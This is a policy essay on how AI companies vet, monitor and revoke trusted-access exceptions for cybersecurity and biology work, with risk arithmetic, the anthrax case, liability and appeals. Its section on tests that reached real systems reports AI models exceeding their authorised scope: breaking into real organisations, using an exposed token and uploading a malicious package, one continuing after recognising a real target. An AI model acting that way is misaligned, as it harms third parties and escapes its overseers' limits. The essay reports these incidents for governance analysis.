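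The harm from excluding individuals depends on whether institutions would find the same flaws anyway. The best evidence that they wouldn't comes from web browsers. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) collected security reports spanning a decade or more for Firefox and for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Outsiders sent 12,221 of the 25,358 Chromium reports (48%) and 1,837 of the 6,066 Firefox reports (30%). They also tended to find different types of flaw from the in-house teams.

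Few of these flaws had a second finder. In the versions of Chromium that ordinary people use, someone else independently reported only 8.6% of them. If the one person who would have found a flaw stays away, it may therefore remain open for longer. (The true figure for rediscovery is probably higher, because a fix ends the search and criminals don't file reports.)

However, many of these outsiders work for security firms. Atefi and colleagues also found that outsiders reported different types of flaws from those attackers exploited, so the number of reports overstates how much protection they gave.

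In *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues come closer to counting independent researchers by tracing who reported 4,756 flaws in Mozilla's products, the Linux kernel and two other open-source projects. About half of the reports came from people who stated an affiliation, so independent researchers contributed at most about half, and probably less, since some people don't mention their employer.

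Large companies also pay outsiders well for this work. Microsoft paid 344 researchers $17 million in the year to mid-2025, according to Microsoft (2025), and 562 researchers over $20 million the following year. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports more than $17 million for over 700 researchers in 2025. These totals include people with employers as well as independent researchers.

AI may reduce the share of flaws that individuals find, compared with these studies. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026) notes that Microsoft's average payment per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $35,000, and suggests that AI tools are producing many reports of simpler flaws. Software makers can also use AI to find more flaws themselves, as Mozilla did with Mythos. But the browser evidence is strong enough that a programme that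 excluded individuals entirely would probably leave some serious flaws unfound.

### Why the number of users misleads

Suppose that everyone with an exception has a 0.1% chance each year of misusing it or losing the account to a thief. (This number and the others in the example are invented.) A freelancer then has a 0.1% chance of an incident in a year. An organisation with 75 users, the most that Anthropic allows in its Red Team tier, avoids an incident only if all 75 users do. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is:

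1 − 0.999⁷⁵ ≈ 7.2%

Risk per user is a fairer comparison than total risk. The organisation has 72 times the freelancer's total risk, but it also has 75 people doing useful work. If the AI company turned it down and approved 75 freelancers instead, the chance of an incident would still be 7.2%.

Risk per unit of useful work is a better measure still, because an idle account can be stolen even though nobody is using it to find flaws. Suppose each active user finds ten serious flaws a year. The freelancer then finds 10,000 flaws for every expected incident. If only 15 of the organisation's 75 users are active, they find 150 flaws a year, while the 75 accounts produce 0.075 expected incidents. That is one incident for every 2,000 flaws, five times the freelancer's rate. Closing the 60 idle accounts would make the two rates equal.

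Good controls could then make the institution safer. Hardware keys and company-managed laptops might prevent 80% of thefts, and background checks and supervision might prevent 20% of deliberate misuse. If theft and misuse each account for half of the 0.1% risk per user, these controls would cut it to 0.05%. Careless management, with shared passwords and accounts that stay open after people leave, might instead raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%.

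| Holder | Yearly risk per user | Users | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| One freelancer | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| One freelancer with a hardware key and a secure laptop | 0.06% | 1 | 0.06% |
| 75 freelancers, approved separately | 0.1% | 75 | 7.2% |
| Organisation with no special controls | 0.1% | 75 | 7.2% |
| Organisation with good controls | 0.05% | 75 | 3.7% |
| Careless organisation | 0.2% | 75 | 13.9% |

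In this example, most of the benefit comes from protecting accounts, which a freelancer can also do. If she does, her risk falls to 0.06%, only slightly above that of a well-run organisation. The remaining gap comes from colleagues and background checks. It would be wider if supervision prevented most deliberate misuse, but nobody has measured how much it prevents.

The calculation also treats each user's risk as separate, but in an organisation it often isn't. A thief who takes over an administrator's account may be able to use all 75 users' access at once. In the extreme case where every incident has a single shared cause, the organisation's yearly chance of an incident is only 0.1%, but that incident exposes all 75 accounts. Whether this is worse depends on the harm. The other 74 accounts add almost nothing for a thief who wants one exploit, but a thief who wants to attack thousands of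 companies before anyone notices could use them all.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several media organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After a seven-year investigation, the FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biological defence laboratory in Maryland. If the FBI is right, the attacker was a trusted scientist at the kind of institution that access programmes favour.

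The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the case against Ivins. Genetic tests led investigators to RMR-1029, a flask of spores that he had produced and looked after. In the days before each mailing, he had been alone late at night and at weekends in the laboratory that held it. He didn't keep such hours before or afterwards and couldn't explain them. Investigators say they ruled out everyone else with access to the flask. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court tested this evidence. He had denied involvement, and his lawyer and some colleagues maintained that he was innocent, according to CBS News.

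At the FBI's request, a National Academies committee reviewed the science but not the question of guilt. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the genetic results were consistent with RMR-1029 as the source but didn't prove it. The FBI hadn't rigorously explored the possibility that some of the mutations shared by the flask and the letters might have arisen separately. Somebody would also have had to grow more spores from the flask, and the committee found no scientific basis for estimating how long the preparation took, which could have been two or three days or several months. The late nights fit the FBI's account more easily if it took days.

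The Department of Justice replied that the investigation as a whole had identified Ivins, and that science alone rarely solves a case. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) later found that the FBI's contractors had generally validated their genetic tests, but the bureau had no common framework for them and one contractor had skipped a key check. The evidence against Ivins is substantial, but his guilt remains unproved.

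The laboratory's controls look weak either way. CBS News' *Panel* describes a court-ordered review of Ivins's psychiatric records. Ivins left his psychiatric history off his medical forms, but on other forms he named a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before the laboratory hired him. The background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The panel concluded that the history would have disqualified him from a security clearance, and so from working with anthrax. Its members knew how the case had ended, which makes warning signs easier to see, but the investigators could have questioned the psychiatrist without that knowledge.

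The Army gave Ivins a security clearance in 2004, three years after the anthrax letters, and didn't require periodic reinvestigations until 2009, CBS News reported. He kept his access to the strain until November 2007, when the FBI searched his house. ProPublica also reported that security at the laboratory was spotty and that many people had access to anthrax. The panel recommended changes to how the government screens people who receive or keep such access, according to Lawfare.

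If the FBI had the wrong man, the source was still probably an institution. The letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists isolated from a dead cow in 1981 and then shared among laboratories. (The committee did mention inconsistent traces of Ames DNA from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme, and it wanted a fuller review of them.)

One case can't show how common malicious insiders are, but it suggests that an AI company should be sceptical when an institution attests to background checks, because the Army had far more power to investigate its staff than a university has. It also suggests that a check at the start isn't enough for someone who will have access for decades.

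Detailed records also helped clear an innocent man. The first person publicly suspected was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory and had almost unrestricted access to the Ames strain. Investigators eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held RMR-1029. An AI company that logs requests by person could clear an innocent scientist quickly. Logs might also have recorded something like those late nights as they happened, but scientists often work late, and the pattern looked suspicious only once investigators knew the dates of the mailings.

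### Three applicants

The difference between an institution and an individual becomes less clear in particular cases. The three applicants here are invented.

The first is an independent bug hunter with five years of public credits for finding browser flaws. She has found a crash and wants a model to help her work out whether an attacker could exploit it. She could cause real but limited harm, because she works on one flaw at a time and the browser maker can fix it. Her record is public, the browser maker will check her results, and there is only one account to protect. An AI company should approve her to use the model to confirm flaws once she passes an identity check and registers a hardware key.

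Anthropic counts independent bug bounty work as internal use, so an independent researcher doesn't need the second approval that firms need for serving clients. But she may have to write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and Anthropic reserves exploit development for organisations. A researcher with 50 credits therefore faces the same limit as a novice. That seems too strict for someone with her record, provided she can do the work somewhere the exploit can't easily escape.

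The second applicant is a university virology laboratory with 12 members, which wants help redesigning a viral surface protein for a vaccine. An institution is essential here because the work needs a secure laboratory and a biosafety committee can confirm that the project exists. OpenAI can also ask an approved organisation for more documents at any time, so it can recheck the laboratory, which the Army failed to do with Ivins.

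But the committee's approval is weak evidence of what each member might do with the answers. The AI company should approve only the vaccine project, not virology in general, and should admit only the members who need the model. If four of the 12 need it, the yearly chance of an incident falls from 1.2% to 0.4%, at the invented rate of 0.1% per member. Even 0.4% would be far too high for help with making a virus more contagious, so the exception should exclude that help.

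The third applicant is a testing firm that two friends registered 14 months ago. Both hold offensive security certificates, and they have a reference from one client. The firm is formally an institution and could meet Anthropic's conditions for a small firm, but in practice it is two freelancers with a company name. When it attests that it has checked its employees' backgrounds, the founders are vouching for themselves. If one founder turns to crime, the only person likely to notice is the other, who is a friend.

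The clients are a better check because each one has to authorise the test, knows which systems it covers and expects a report at the end. An AI company could approve the firm for two users after confirming the reference. For the first few jobs, it could also wait to loosen its safeguards until the firm uploads the signed authorisation. The same conditions would work for a freelance penetration tester. If she can show signed authorisations from three clients, the AI company has little reason to prefer the firm's application to hers.

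These decisions depend on how much harm one answer could do, how many people would have access, and whether anyone with a reason to object would notice misuse. Institutional status is a rough sign of the third factor, good in the case of the virology laboratory but almost worthless in the case of the two friends.

### Sponsorship

An individual could become subject to an institution's checks by finding a sponsor. A university might vouch for a visiting researcher, or an open-source foundation for a volunteer who maintains important software. The sponsor would confirm the person's identity and work, monitor how they used the exception, and tell the AI company when the relationship ended. Shared registrations in US drug research work in a similar way.

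A sponsor is useful only if it knows the person and would suffer if it were wrong. A foundation that vouched for anyone who paid $200 would add a fee without screening applicants. One remedy is to let each sponsor vouch for only a few people, and to lower that limit if one of them misuses the exception. The sponsor would then have a reason to choose carefully, but also to choose only people it already knows, which would leave out talented strangers.

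Alexopoulos and colleagues found that people reporting a flaw for the first time contributed significantly to the yearly total in all four projects they studied. A good sponsorship scheme would therefore need a way to admit newcomers, such as offering a place to anyone whose reported flaw the project has confirmed. Sponsorship would still suit some researchers badly whatever its terms, because someone who looks for flaws in a foundation's own software may not want to depend on that foundation for access.

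### Supervised environments

If the bug hunter needs an exploit, the AI company could load the browser onto a virtual machine it controls, with no internet connection, and have the model write and run the exploit there. She could watch it work and take away a description of the flaw and a recording as proof, but the exploit would stay on the machine. A reviewer could check what she exported.

This would give an individual some of the supervision an organisation provides. It resembles Anthropic's rule that clients of a managed service see only finished work. It would also reduce the damage from a stolen account, because the thief would be confined to the same machine.

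Supervised environments work best when the dangerous thing is a file. A skilled researcher could still memorise the idea behind an exploit and rebuild it at home, though that takes time and ability. In biology the idea is often the dangerous part, and a scientist who reads a toxin recipe on a locked screen can write it down. Supervised environments would therefore help the bug hunter much more than they would help anyone outside an institution who wanted to do virology.

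They would also be expensive, and some researchers would refuse to use them. The AI company would see unpublished flaws in other companies' products. Those flaws are valuable, and the company might be tempted to use them. A testing firm may have promised its client that nobody else will see the code. If reviewers fell behind, a researcher could wait a week to export a one-page report.

### Trust that grows with a record

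Another option is to start every applicant with modest permissions and extend them as evidence builds up. Anthropic does a little of this by granting a lower tier while it reviews an application for a higher one. But an individual can't earn a higher tier through years of good conduct.

A record is most useful against impatient attackers. Imagine that a programme mistakenly approves ten malicious people. Eight want to use the exception quickly, and monitoring catches half of those who remain each year. The other two are prepared to wait. After three years, one of the eight is left, along with both of the patient ones. The number of malicious users has fallen by 70%, but two of the three survivors are now the kind of attacker who plans years ahead, and they are about to receive a higher tier. (These numbers are invented too.)

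People and their circumstances also change, so a good record may not predict how someone will behave later. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years, and a system that rewarded long service would have given him the highest level of access. According to prosecutors, he feared in 2001 that his vaccine programme was about to end. An AI company should therefore repeat its checks before each promotion and occasionally afterwards, and let permissions lapse when someone stops using them.

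A person's record should also be in the kind of work the exception covers. Of the more than 2,000 reporters whom Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, only 83 had reported flaws in two or more of the four projects. Someone who has found memory errors in Firefox for years has shown skill and good conduct in that work, but not a need for help attacking industrial control systems. A long qualifying period would also exclude many useful people. Even among the ten most productive reporters for the Linux kernel, the median time between first and latest report was about three years, so a programme that required three clean years before granting anything useful would admit many of them around the time they stopped reporting.

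It would be better to allow low-risk work after an identity check, then expand access based on completed work that someone else has confirmed, such as accepted flaw reports or tests that a client authorised. A productive newcomer could qualify within months. An impostor could too, but would at least have to help defenders by finding and reporting real flaws. That risk is probably acceptable for exploit development, where software makers can usually repair the damage, but it isn't acceptable for dangerous virology, because a few months of honest work would do little to deter an attacker.

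## Who answers for misuse after approval?

At least one impostor may already have built trust by reporting real flaws. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the criminal had broken into and extorted. A reviewer who knew only about the bounties would have seen a good record. Companies therefore attach duties to an approval and keep the power to revoke it.

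### What an approved user agrees to

An approval normally covers only the work described in the application. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, a September 2026 email to a successful applicant, Anthropic loosened its safeguards only for the uses the applicant had described. It added that it would monitor the account and could narrow or revoke the permission.

OpenAI describes a customer's duties in most detail in its biology contract, as it stood on September 1, 2026. The named person who watches for insider threats must also oversee everyone's use of the access. The customer must notify OpenAI within 24 hours about misuse, stolen logins and breaches of the terms. It must also report in writing when anything in its application stops being true, and failing to do so is a material breach of the contract.

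Suppose a laboratory manager discovers on Saturday morning that a former student's login is still active and that somebody used it on Friday night. She has to report it within 24 hours, before she knows who it was, though the wording leaves it unclear whether the 24 hours run from Friday night or Saturday morning. The short deadline lets OpenAI close the login while the laboratory investigates. But OpenAI can also suspend the whole laboratory without a refund, which gives her a reason to wait until she is sure. A promise to treat prompt reports leniently would make managers less likely to delay.

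In Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, everyone an organisation adds must meet the security requirements of its tier. Until December 15, 2026, members with Defense Access can use only API keys that expire within seven days. Another case in Anthropic's September report shows the reason for such a rule. Criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. With a seven-day limit, the stolen key would have stopped working within a week, and the criminals could have continued only if they could also steal its replacement.

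Access becomes harder to supervise when a security firm uses it for clients. In October, Anthropic asked firms offering a managed service to confirm six security commitments. In June, OpenAI launched a partner programme that lets approved vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into what they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In both cases, the AI company relies on the vendor to notice when a client misuses the model.

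Rules for renewal are less developed. Press accounts describe fixed terms for Anthropic's biology permissions, but neither its cybersecurity rules nor OpenAI's biology terms set an expiry date. Both companies can instead recheck a customer at any time. This is flexible, but a permission that nobody has to renew can easily outlast the project that justified it.

### Why companies keep the records

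An attacker can send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through. If each has a 0.5% chance, at least one of 500 attempts will succeed about 92% of the time. To detect that one person is making repeated attempts, a system has to keep a record of requests instead of discarding each one after checking it.

Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, then deletes them unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff can't read them by default. When an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it. Anthropic logs each time they do, and they can't alter the log. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company retain and review this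 data despite any earlier promise of zero data retention.

Members of the cybersecurity programme must accept data retention and, by default, human review of flags. By contrast, OpenAI separated access to GPT-5.5-Cyber from data retention in August 2026, so a customer that already had zero data retention could keep it.

Keeping records for thirty days is a compromise. It would cover an attack that takes a week, but if someone spread a project over a year, reviewers might see only the latest month. Keeping records for a year would help reviewers, but it would also give a thief about twelve times as much confidential research to steal.

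Confidentiality is the main objection to monitoring. Banks, law firms and drug companies often have legal duties that limit who may see their information, and an AI company's reviewer usually isn't allowed to. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned in June that safety monitoring had also brought the possibility of government access to customers' data. Laboratories have the same worry about unpublished results.

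Customer-controlled storage is an attempt to keep past activity available for monitoring without handing the records to the AI company. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, announced in September 2026, describes a system in which the customer can keep the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to look. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

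This suits a large bank, which already has cleared staff who investigate insiders, but it works very badly for a front company, where the people who receive the warning are the people it is about. Much the same problem would arise if one of the two friends who run a small testing firm turned to crime. Anthropic could reduce the risk by having the software send it the type and number of serious flags, without the underlying text, and by suspending access automatically if the customer doesn't respond.

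On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still described the system as forthcoming. Until it arrives, the company can withdraw some customers' zero-retention arrangement, including after misuse, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

### Who pays when someone is harmed

Suppose a tester uses her employer's Red Team Access to break into a hospital's network and sell its patient records. She has committed a crime and owes the hospital damages, but she probably can't pay them. The hospital would then seek the money from her employer and the AI company.

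Courts usually hold employers liable for wrongs that employees commit as part of their work, but often not for private crimes. The hospital might therefore have to argue that the tester's employer supervised her carelessly, for example by leaving her access open after a colleague complained. A claim against the AI company would be harder, because the hospital would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, that a failure by the company contributed to the break-in, and that the tester's crime didn't break the chain of causation.

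Courts have settled very little about who is liable for misuse of AI models. It is unclear how far the law should treat a model as a product rather than a service. A product's maker can be liable for a defect without having been careless, while someone harmed by a service normally has to prove carelessness. It is also unclear how vetting affects liability. A thorough review is evidence that the company took care, but it creates a record of what the company knew about the applicant before it loosened the safeguards.

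Contracts settle some of the questions between the provider and its customer. OpenAI's biology terms include an indemnity, which requires the customer to cover what OpenAI owes to third parties, including legal fees, when somebody uses the approved credentials in breach of the terms. OpenAI exempts government bodies that can't legally give an indemnity. The wording might cover misuse by a thief with a stolen login as well as by an employee. The indemnity doesn't cover harm that occurs while the customer is following the terms.

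A customer's indemnity protects OpenAI only up to the amount the customer can pay. If a victim wins $20 million from OpenAI and the customer is a start-up with $2 million, OpenAI bears most of the loss. The indemnity also doesn't stop the victim from suing OpenAI, because she isn't a party to the contract.

Anthropic's July terms cap its liability to customers for beta or preview services at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less, so a laboratory whose experiment fails because of a preview model would recover little. The cap doesn't bind people harmed by the model who aren't customers.

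It makes sense for an institution to pay when its staff share passwords, because only the institution can stop them. But comparing activity across thousands of accounts is something only the AI company can do. If its system flags an attack and nobody at the company acts for a week, an indemnity that makes the customer pay for all the losses weakens the company's incentive to respond faster next time.

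### The biology accounts that Anthropic closed

Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which people who had disguised their location used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The company closed several of the accounts in May 2026.

The weapons work is only suspected. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't claim that they meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Outsiders therefore can't check Anthropic's judgement.

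The scientists had not obtained exceptions under false pretences. They used ordinary accounts, in some cases through resellers, so the stage that failed was control over who could open and use an account. The safeguards had mixed results after that:

- **A grant application on chikungunya**, a mosquito-borne virus, proposed changes affecting how it spreads and evades immunity. A classifier blocked the request, and its link to a military research institute prompted an investigation. Anthropic found a platform serving dozens of life scientists and closed the accounts, but the operator was back within days.
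- **A bird flu researcher** exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on stronger models confined the work to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged that they had given mainly clerical help.
- **A grant application on poxviruses** went through Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the research focused on weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.
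- **Two toxin projects** met little resistance because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from known weapons of catastrophic potential, and these researchers were studying new compounds with possible medical uses.

The chikungunya case also supports retaining records of requests. The platform used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of its users' requests. Those users kept reaching Claude through such services after the bans.

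Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The toxin cases support part of that argument, since no one could tell from the text of a request what the work was for. But the bird flu researcher belonged to a credible institution and might have submitted a respectable application. A programme would have had to reject the application because of the location or the experiment itself, or catch the problem by monitoring. A trusted customer could also still resell its access.

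### Tests that reached real systems

The testers in the summer 2026 incidents had undisputed permission to lower the models' safeguards, but they made the mistake of letting the models reach real computers.

In a test that began on July 25, Britain's AI Security Institute told models to break into simulated networks and find a hidden piece of information. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the institute named some systems as off limits but didn't say how the models were allowed to use the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and used an access token that another lab's model had left exposed. It also put attack code on a public server, though the setup didn't work.

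The institute counted 19 such events, two by Sol and the rest by another lab's models. Anthropic confirmed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in the test. The limits on the test had failed, but the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days late, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

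At Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several labs, the models had internet access by accident, although their instructions said they had none. In one test, the target's invented name matched a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes similar accidents that the company found when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Claude models had broken into three organisations. Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the library removed it. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

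The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until late July. The two organisations it could reach by then hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the logs live could have prevented the break-ins or exposed them sooner. Containment and monitoring both failed, and better vetting of the testers would not have helped.

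Responsibility is harder to assign than in the hospital example, because no human meant to attack anyone. US law on computer break-ins generally requires intent, so a victim might do better suing Irregular for negligence in the faulty setup, or Anthropic for negligence in failing to check it. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but that statement doesn't commit it to compensating victims.

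Notification times also varied. Anthropic identified all three incidents on Friday, July 24, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday. The AI Security Institute told OpenAI on August 3, six days after noticing the activity. A biology customer that waited that long would have broken OpenAI's 24-hour rule. Evaluators who work with lowered safeguards should have a deadline at least as short.

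### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The April 2026 break-in to Claude Mythos Preview began with a contractor's access. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

Anthropic confirmed less than Bloomberg reported. A spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

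If Bloomberg's account is right, the weak point was the security of a supplier that no applicant for an exception would deal with. Monitoring also seems to have missed the group until a journalist asked, perhaps because the group reportedly avoided cybersecurity work and so did little that a misuse detector would flag. Comparing the accounts using the model with a list of those entitled to use it should have been enough to find the group.

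### Approved users who lost their access

Wrongly removing an exception is also a failure, even if nobody outside the affected team hears about it. A defender who loses her tools halfway through an investigation may take longer to remove an intruder from the network.

On August 19, 2026, individuals with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue access began reporting that they had lost it without warning, including one who had received it eight days earlier. A notice in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* attributed the loss to a technical issue and told those affected to look for an email about verifying themselves again. OpenAI also called the disruption its own error on its help page. Five researchers told TechCrunch that they had lost access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, an automated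 news summary.

The fault and the removals are established, but what happened next is known only from users' accounts. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one person reports losing access after more than a month. Support staff confirmed the technical problem and advised the person to apply again, but the new check found them ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. Others wrote that the link in OpenAI's email didn't work, or that repeated failures had locked them out.

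OpenAI may still have been right to find the person ineligible. It says its verification process was at fault, so it may have approved some people who never qualified. But the person had no way to learn whether the mistake was the original approval, the removal or the second refusal. The withdrawal stage failed either way, because OpenAI left people to work out from a forum what had happened to them.

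### Notice, reasons and appeal

| | Anthropic, cybersecurity (December 2, 2026) | OpenAI, Daybreak (August 2026) | OpenAI, biology (September 1, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Emails decisions on applications; promises no warning before withdrawal | Emailed people affected by the August fault, some of whom had already lost access | Promises none before suspension |
| Reasons | Promises none in individual cases | Support can't add details about a result | Promises none |
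| Another chance | Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days | No retries or appeals of verification, except that people affected by the fault could reapply | Describes no appeal |

Anthropic says it may withdraw cybersecurity access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI has wider discretion over biology customers, since it can take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or business.

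Anthropic gives some ordinary users a clearer way to appeal. Since July 2026, people whose accounts it has flagged but not banned have been able to appeal by verifying their identity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Verifying identity wouldn't settle most disputes over an exception. For example, a penetration tester flagged for attacking a bank has already shown her passport and needs to show the bank's written permission.

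Appeals are important because even good monitoring will mostly flag innocent people. Consider a hypothetical programme with 10,000 approved users, five of them malicious. If monitoring flags four of the five in a year and only 0.5% of the rest, it flags about 54 people, about 50 of whom did nothing wrong. If the company permanently removed everyone flagged, more than nine in ten removals would be mistaken.

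It could still suspend all 54 at once, since a few days' interruption usually does much less harm than a successful attack. In a fair process, it would then tell each person the same day and give a general reason, such as "we could not confirm that the owner authorised this test". Each person could send evidence, and somebody who hadn't made the original decision would rule on it within, say, five working days. The EU system for platform data and the US pathogen programme already provide some of this.

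Companies have good reason to withhold the exact request that triggered a flag, or the threshold for flagging, because those details could teach attackers how to avoid detection. But an attacker learns little from hearing that a company registration has expired, and a genuine applicant can fix it the same day.

When the provider caused the problem, as OpenAI did in August, it should restore the person's earlier permission while it checks them again, unless it has a specific reason to think they are dangerous. For high-risk biology, however, access should stay off until the check is complete.

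The company should also suspend as few people as it can. If one member of a 75-person team triggers a flag and the company can identify her from the logs, the other 74 can usually keep working while someone calls her manager.

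## Who should decide who gets an exception?

A tester whose access Anthropic suspends can argue her case only to Anthropic, which wrote the rules, judged her application and earns money if she stays. Most exceptions work this way, but a government could instead license users or share the decision with the company, as the US government does for Anthropic's strictest cybersecurity tier. Or an independent body could check each user once and issue an accreditation that every AI provider accepts.

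### When the company decides

A developer knows more than anyone else about what its model can do, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic went from tightly limiting searches for software vulnerabilities on its public Fable models to generally allowing them. A licensing office that had written the old limit into its permits might have needed months to update them. The developer also holds the logs and can close an account within minutes. Anthropic's two lower cybersecurity tiers and OpenAI's Daybreak are the clearest examples of developers deciding who gets an exception.

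The main danger is that the company has interests of its own. It has a reason to be lenient with a bank that pays for thousands of accounts, and little reason to spend an hour on a freelancer's application. It may also have to judge a competitor. A start-up that sells code-scanning software competes with Anthropic's Claude Security, yet it needs Anthropic's permission to use Mythos. Anthropic doesn't always shut out rivals; Google was among the first members of Project Glasswing. But Anthropic doesn't promise to explain individual refusals, so a rejected start-up couldn't tell whether the reason was security or commercial interest.

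In April 2026, OpenAI said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers". By November it was offering GPT-6 Cyber only to a limited number of organisations. Caution is reasonable with a model so good at hacking, but giving the best tool to only a few defenders is picking winners. OpenAI could keep the restriction and come closer to its April position by publishing what an organisation must show to qualify.

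### The June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use its strongest models. It issued an export control order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

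The order ended in two steps. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 selected US companies and federal agencies, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), his letter removed the licence requirement even for a "deemed export", which in US law means giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country.

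Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

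Mythos, the version with looser safeguards, therefore came back five days before Fable. That makes sense if officials trusted the 100 organisations more than Fable's safeguards. For those five days, officials were in effect choosing who held exceptions. Their influence continued after the controls ended, as Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos to the rest of Glasswing's members, including those abroad.

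Nationality is a poor test of whether someone will misuse a model. It would have allowed access to an American criminal while excluding a Canadian hospital's security team. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* nevertheless advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Anthropic could apply a future order based on nationality more precisely to individuals with exceptions, because they have already shown identity documents. A foreign researcher might then lose her access while her American colleagues kept theirs.

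### Approval customer by customer

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same thing that month. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 as a preview to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

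OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but it hadn't expected to need approval for each customer. It complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. But it objected that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, and said it shouldn't become the long-term default. The administration had lifted the restrictions by July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying OpenAI didn't need one.

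The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), supports the official because it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. But OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after an export order took its main rival's best models off the market. A company in that position will probably treat a government request as an instruction.

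### What the order and the accord cover

The executive order told officials to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of a classified test, whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq concludes that the government has a say in who gets early access and which models need special treatment.

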